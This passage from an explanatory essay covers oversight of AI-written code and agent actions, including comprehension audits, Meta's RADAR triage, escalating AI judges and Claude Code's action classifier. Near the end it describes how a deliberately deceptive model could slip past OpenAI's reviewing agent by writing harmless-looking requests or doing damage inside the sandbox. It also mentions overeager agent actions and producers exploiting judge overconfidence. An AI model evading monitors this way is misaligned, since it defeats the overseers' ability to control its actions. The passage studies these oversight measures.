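2. The auditors study the contribution without telling the people responsible. If they see little risk, they can stop here and write a short report explaining why, but they can't drop a contribution that was part of the random sample.
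3. They then call a meeting at short notice, which might last up to ninety minutes. The people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person must have understood it when the team approved the work.

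In an invented example, a team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best model. Reviewers have approved every pull request. The team leader tells the auditors that the system excludes experiments that stop early. A colleague looks at the code and finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the system could promote a model from an unfinished experiment. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

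A failed audit would pause all releases that depend on the contribution, including internal ones, until the team fixes the problem and shows the auditors that it understands the work. If a team failed repeatedly, the company would suspend the team's permission to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Individuals wouldn't face discipline. The team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal.

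If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the auditors record the result as "Unable to Assess". Until the meeting happens, the contribution is under the same restrictions as one that failed, so a team gains nothing by being unavailable. The international rule for invoices that can't be checked is similar. Auditors must also go ahead with random selections, which protects against swapping hard contributions for easy ones.

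### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues say the audit requires a team to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the research process, but not why a model behaves as it does beyond what is generally known in the field. This is their answer to the objection that every team would fail because nobody fully understands how large AI models work. To discourage cramming before the meeting, the notice is short and the auditors ask unscripted follow-up questions.

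Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may also be reluctant to fail it, and competing companies may weaken the standard to move faster. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a legal requirement for outside audits by auditors the company doesn't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

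A more basic objection is that AI reviewers could check the work, so people wouldn't need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI review is adequate by itself. That is reasonable for now, but it depends on how good AI review becomes. A team can also understand its work and still be wrong. In a second invented example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis of an odd test result, because the engineer recognises the flaw when the auditors ask about it.

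A pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit, which is fairly high. Bodkin and colleagues would count the auditors' preparation as a success if it stayed within budget 90% of the time. Two of the 22 could therefore overrun by any amount. If those two were hard cases that took ten times as long to prepare as each of the others, they would use about half of all the preparation time.

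The sample is also too small to catch rare failures. If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if 5% would fail, and 459 if 1% would. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect a general loss of understanding, for which a small sample is enough. Auditors would need some indication of where to look to find a single dangerous contribution among hundreds of sound ones.

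## Triage in use: sending only some AI work to human reviewers

People who review AI-written code also need guidance on where to look, and several companies now have automated systems that provide it. These systems are a test of whether triage can turn to advantage the fact that some work takes more effort to check than other work. Meta has published a detailed account of one.

### How Meta's RADAR works

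Over one year, the lines of code in each change that Meta's developers merged roughly doubled, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges some changes without human review and sends the others to people. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe its stages:

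1. RADAR sorts changes by author and source. Some come from people, some from AI tools, and some from deterministic scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Once engineers have approved such a script, its changes skip the risk score and the AI review.
2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that requires extra reviews. Human authors need a suitable role and an on-call team. Some AI changes come from a "runbook", a standing prompt for one type of task. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reverted them.
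3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident. A threshold of P20 lets through only the safest 20% of changes. The default is P5 for human authors, P20 for most AI sources and P50 for trusted runbooks, though each part of the company can set its own.
4. A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal, such as a possible security hole, sends the change to a person.
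5. The automated tests must have acceptable results.
6. Approved AI changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Human authors can merge at once and have a colleague review the change later, and RADAR waives the later review if the change also meets stricter criteria.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling up to 25,000 a day. Its approval rate reached 60% after Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so this presumably means changes reviewed by people took several times as long to close.

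### What the low incident rate shows

Engineers reverted the changes RADAR picked a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of this gap would exist even if human review made no difference, because RADAR picks changes with low predicted risk.

Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate is about a thirteenth of the rate for flagged changes. The risk score alone could therefore produce much of the gap, and the eligibility rules and the AI review remove more of the risky changes.

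The rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. If nobody else merged those, the rates for the changes that did go live would be 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate just over half.

Meta could isolate the effect of skipping human review by randomly sending half of the changes that pass every stage to a person anyway. The trial would have to be very large. Suppose ordinary changes cause an incident once in 1,000 and RADAR's once in 50,000. The trial would need about 1.2 million changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in RADAR's rate. At 15,000 approvals a day, it would last five months, and people would have to review 7,500 changes a day that RADAR now handles. If reverts are more common than incidents, a smaller trial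 could measure reverts instead. Meta could also have people review a random sample of merged changes and count how many they would have rejected. The later reviews of human-written changes could supply some of this evidence.

In a more directly relevant footnote, the paper reports that experts examined all the incidents and that none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean that human review wouldn't have prevented them. People who already know about a bug tend to find it obvious, which would make the experts more likely to say a reviewer would have caught it, so the finding is useful evidence. However, the paper gives only the ratio, not the number of incidents.

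The evidence for relaxing the threshold is weaker. Adams and colleagues give revert and incident rates only for all of RADAR's changes together, so the changes between P25 and P50 could be noticeably riskier without much effect on the overall rates. Separate rates for that group would show whether they are.

### The work left for people

Triage changes the mix of work that reaches human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 changes a week. Sixty take five minutes each, 38 take 20 minutes and two take five hours. An automated system then takes over the 60 quick ones.

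| | Before triage | After triage |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to review | 100 | 40 |
| Total time | 27.7 hours | 22.7 hours |
| Mean time per change | 16.6 min | 34 min |
| Share of time on the two hard cases | 36% | 44% |

Triage removes 60% of the changes but only 18% of the review time. A quota based on the old average would require 3.6 changes an hour, but the reviewer can now do fewer than two. Even if the reviewer approved both hard cases without reading them, the pace would rise only to about 3.2, so they would also have to rush the ordinary changes to meet the quota. If a manager cut review hours by 60% to match the drop in changes, the reviewer would have 11 hours for nearly 23 hours of work.

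Triage shortens the wait if the manager keeps the same hours and drops the old quota. For a reviewer who was busy 80% of the time, the mean wait under the earlier queueing formula is about four hours before triage and a little over two after it. The remaining changes take longer to review on average, but the reviewer has more spare time.

People may also pay more attention if they see fewer routine requests. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command that might do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one of these requests was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

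Testers who had seen more requests had probably also been working longer, so some of the decline may be due to tiredness. Even early in a session, most testers approved the dangerous command, so fewer interruptions alone wouldn't make them reliable. The experiment also used commands a person could recognise as dangerous within seconds, so it provides little evidence about hard cases.

### Low-risk changes that are hard to check

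A complicated clean-up of an internal tool can be almost harmless but take a day to check. RADAR's risk score estimates only the chance of an incident, but its AI review also estimates how much effort a person would need to review the change, and treats a complexity score of 4 or more as a risk signal. RADAR therefore sends a hard-to-check change to a person even if the risk model rates it as safe.

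RADAR's rule makes sense because an AI reviewer's opinion that code is harmless is worth less when the code is hard to follow. The rule also reverses the Patent Office's default of granting patents. But it takes up human reviewers' time where harm is unlikely.

The rule also catches only the difficulty that the AI reviewer can detect in the code, and predictions of review effort were weakest for small changes that looked safe. Even when the rule catches a hard case, people still need time to check it. Meta's results cover the changes RADAR handled, but not how long people spent reviewing the ones it sent them.

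For mechanical edits, RADAR avoids the problem by having engineers check the script instead of its output. If a script takes ten hours to check and makes 10,000 changes, the check takes under four seconds per change on average. This works only when the script does exactly the same thing every time, which is why Meta doesn't extend it to edits that an AI model writes.

A low-risk change that is hard to check can also go back to its author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a change is correct from whether it is easy to review. A correct change may be hard to review because it lacks an explanation or mixes several purposes, and an unfinished change may be easy to review if its limits are stated. The 239 practitioners surveyed for the paper were more willing to review AI-written changes that had a narrow scope, evidence beyond the automated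 tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

Returning the change shifts verification work from the reviewer to the producer, as requiring a formal proof does in mathematics. An AI agent can split up a large change with little effort, but Rahman and colleagues warn that a polished description and generated tests can still leave a reviewer unsure about unusual cases. The rule for returning work therefore has to require more than good presentation.

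### AI judges that escalate when unsure

RADAR relies partly on an AI reviewer's confidence in its own verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of signal on tasks with known answers. JEV is a cheap AI judge that gives a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. In the main test, JEV judged which of two answers was better. The researchers accepted its verdict if JEV gave it a probability of at least 90%. Otherwise, they discarded the verdict and asked GPT-6 Astra, a stronger judge that cost about 277 times as much per judgment.

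They chose the threshold on a small set of examples and then applied it to 1,610 new pairs. JEV escalated 31% of these, which included 85% of its errors. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It was more accurate than GPT-6 alone because the two judges made different mistakes, and JEV's were mostly on pairs where its confidence was low.

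The amount of escalation depended heavily on the task. The table shows the main test's results by benchmark, along with results from a later test on two new sets of problems. For the later test, the researchers chose stricter thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each set.

| Task | Pairs | Escalated | Accuracy of the combination | Accuracy of GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
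| RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences | 1,340 | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, harder reasoning, maths and code | 270 | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Two new sets | 570 | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

If the escalated items went to people, a team that had planned for 250 out of every 1,000 could receive 740. Here they went to another AI judge, and 95% of GPT-6's answers in a timing test arrived within four seconds. An unpredictable number of hard cases is much easier to handle when escalation is cheap and quick, as long as the stronger judge can settle them.

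Confidence was a less reliable signal when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, with the AUC for detecting JEV's errors falling from 0.84 to 0.76. JEV and two other models performed close to chance at detecting made-up claims in free-form text when they had nothing to compare it against, yet their average confidence was above 90%. No confidence threshold would help there, because the judge is as sure of its wrong verdicts as of its right ones. A producer that gains whenever its work passes could exploit this overconfidence.

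Escalation also can't fix mistakes that both judges make. On the 2,332 items where JEV was completely certain, it and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two. About 2% of those verdicts disagreed with the benchmark's answers, although some of those answers are wrong.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

The quality of an agent's confidence signal can matter as much as the agent's accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence. The researchers accepted verdicts with confidence above a threshold and assumed that a clinician would review the rest.

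The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h,

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and h is the chance that a reviewer gets an escalated case right. The researchers set h at 90%. They chose each threshold on half the cases, and then tested whether the other half gave 95% confidence that R was at least 76%.

On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Meeting the target required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's, even though more of Sonnet 5's verdicts were accepted.

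Part of the difference between systems came from how finely they reported confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its own verdicts better than any other system, but its available thresholds were so far apart that 62% of cases needed review. A company could fix that without making the model more accurate, for instance by finding a more finely graded signal.

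The target of 76% is also low for medical work. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This is partly because the assumed reviewer is right only 90% of the time, which caps overall reliability at 90%. Triage saves little when the required reliability is close to the reviewers' own.

Chatrath and colleagues measure human oversight by the number of cases reviewed and acknowledge that the effort per case may vary. If Sonnet 5's escalated cases each took a third longer to review than GPT-5.4's, Sonnet 5 would lose its advantage in hours. This could happen because a system that is better at spotting its own failures may escalate harder cases. Reviewers might also get fewer of those harder cases right than the assumed 90%. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers were right on 68% of its escalated cases, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right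 on about 81%.

### OpenAI's reviewer and an hour-long check

OpenAI has AI review every change and directs people's attention to the problems it finds. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the company reports that a version of its coding model, Codex, reviews every internal pull request. The researchers deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want comments that maximise

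P × S − V − (1 − P) × F,

where P is the chance that the comment is right, S is the cost it saves if so, V is the cost of verifying it, and F is the harm done by a false alarm.

Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being right and would save two hours, while a false alarm does ten minutes' worth of harm. If a developer can verify the comment in five minutes, its expected value is 50 minutes. If verifying it takes an hour, the value is minus five minutes, and the reviewer should withhold it. A reviewer that followed this rule would withhold warnings about bugs that are hard to confirm, unless the bugs were serious enough to justify the time. If the comment would save ten hours instead of two, for example, an hour-long check would be well worth making.

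Triage is difficult because V is often unknown beforehand. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) described several times when a comment from Codex seemed wrong and it took an hour of close investigation to show that it was right. A developer in a hurry would probably have dismissed those comments. OpenAI's developers change their code in response to 52.7% of comments. The rest may include correct warnings that nobody had time to confirm, along with false alarms and trivial points.

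Codex comments on 36% of the pull requests it wrote entirely by itself and gives the rest a clean review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, it may have the same blind spots in both roles. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. However, they report that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, which suggests that the reviews remove real defects.

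### Keeping expensive safety measures for a few tasks

Triage could also make very expensive safety measures affordable. A common objection is that a company that pays for them will lose business to one that doesn't. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that the company needs them only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which he expects to be under 1% of the total. If the measures make a task cost 100 times as much and 0.1% of tasks need them, the total cost rises by about 10%. At 1%, it roughly doubles, so the argument depends on keeping the fraction well under 1%.

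Gooen suggests that developers can learn to recognise critical tasks, such as moving a major company's database, and give them to more reliable agents. They can also design work so that critical steps happen in only a few places, as companies do when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account. Gooen accepts that the plan would fail if the risk were spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect it to be. One reader asked what "top" meant in the "top" percentage of tasks, since tasks can be ranked by risk or by the capability of the model doing them. Gooen meant the tasks where reliability matters most.

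The main objection to this argument is that any person or system that picks out those tasks will make mistakes. Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code's actions gives an idea of how many. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter looks at each action that isn't already on a safe list, and a slower stage reasons about the ones it flags. The second stage cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

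Suppose a company used a sorter with those final error rates to find the 0.1% of actions that need treatment at 100 times the usual cost. It would flag about 0.5% of all actions, most of them harmless, and total cost would rise by 48% instead of 10%. It would also leave 17% of the dangerous actions without extra protection. Using the fast filter alone would miss fewer dangerous actions but raise the total cost to about nine and a half times the original. These figures illustrate how sensitive the argument is to the sorter's errors. They are not cost estimates, because catastrophic tasks may be easier to recognise than the overeager actions in Anthropic's test.

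Gooen's second suggestion, restricting where critical steps can happen, reduces the sorter's work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by coding agents, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can affect. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720, which people would otherwise have had to approve, and refused seven. In four cases the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked a person.

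The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test, so it misses some. Trębacz and colleagues say it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewing agent doesn't monitor.

To learn how much its sorter misses, a company has to check some of the actions the sorter lets through. Auditors weight their samples by the money at stake, but if the company weighted its sample by the sorter's own scores, it would pick too few of the actions whose stakes the sorter had underestimated. At least part of the sample therefore has to be random. If one in 10,000 of the passed actions were dangerous, the company would need to check about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is far too many for people to check carefully.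 Gooen's expensive agents could do it, and checking a random 0.1% of actions at 100 times the usual cost would add another 10% to the total.
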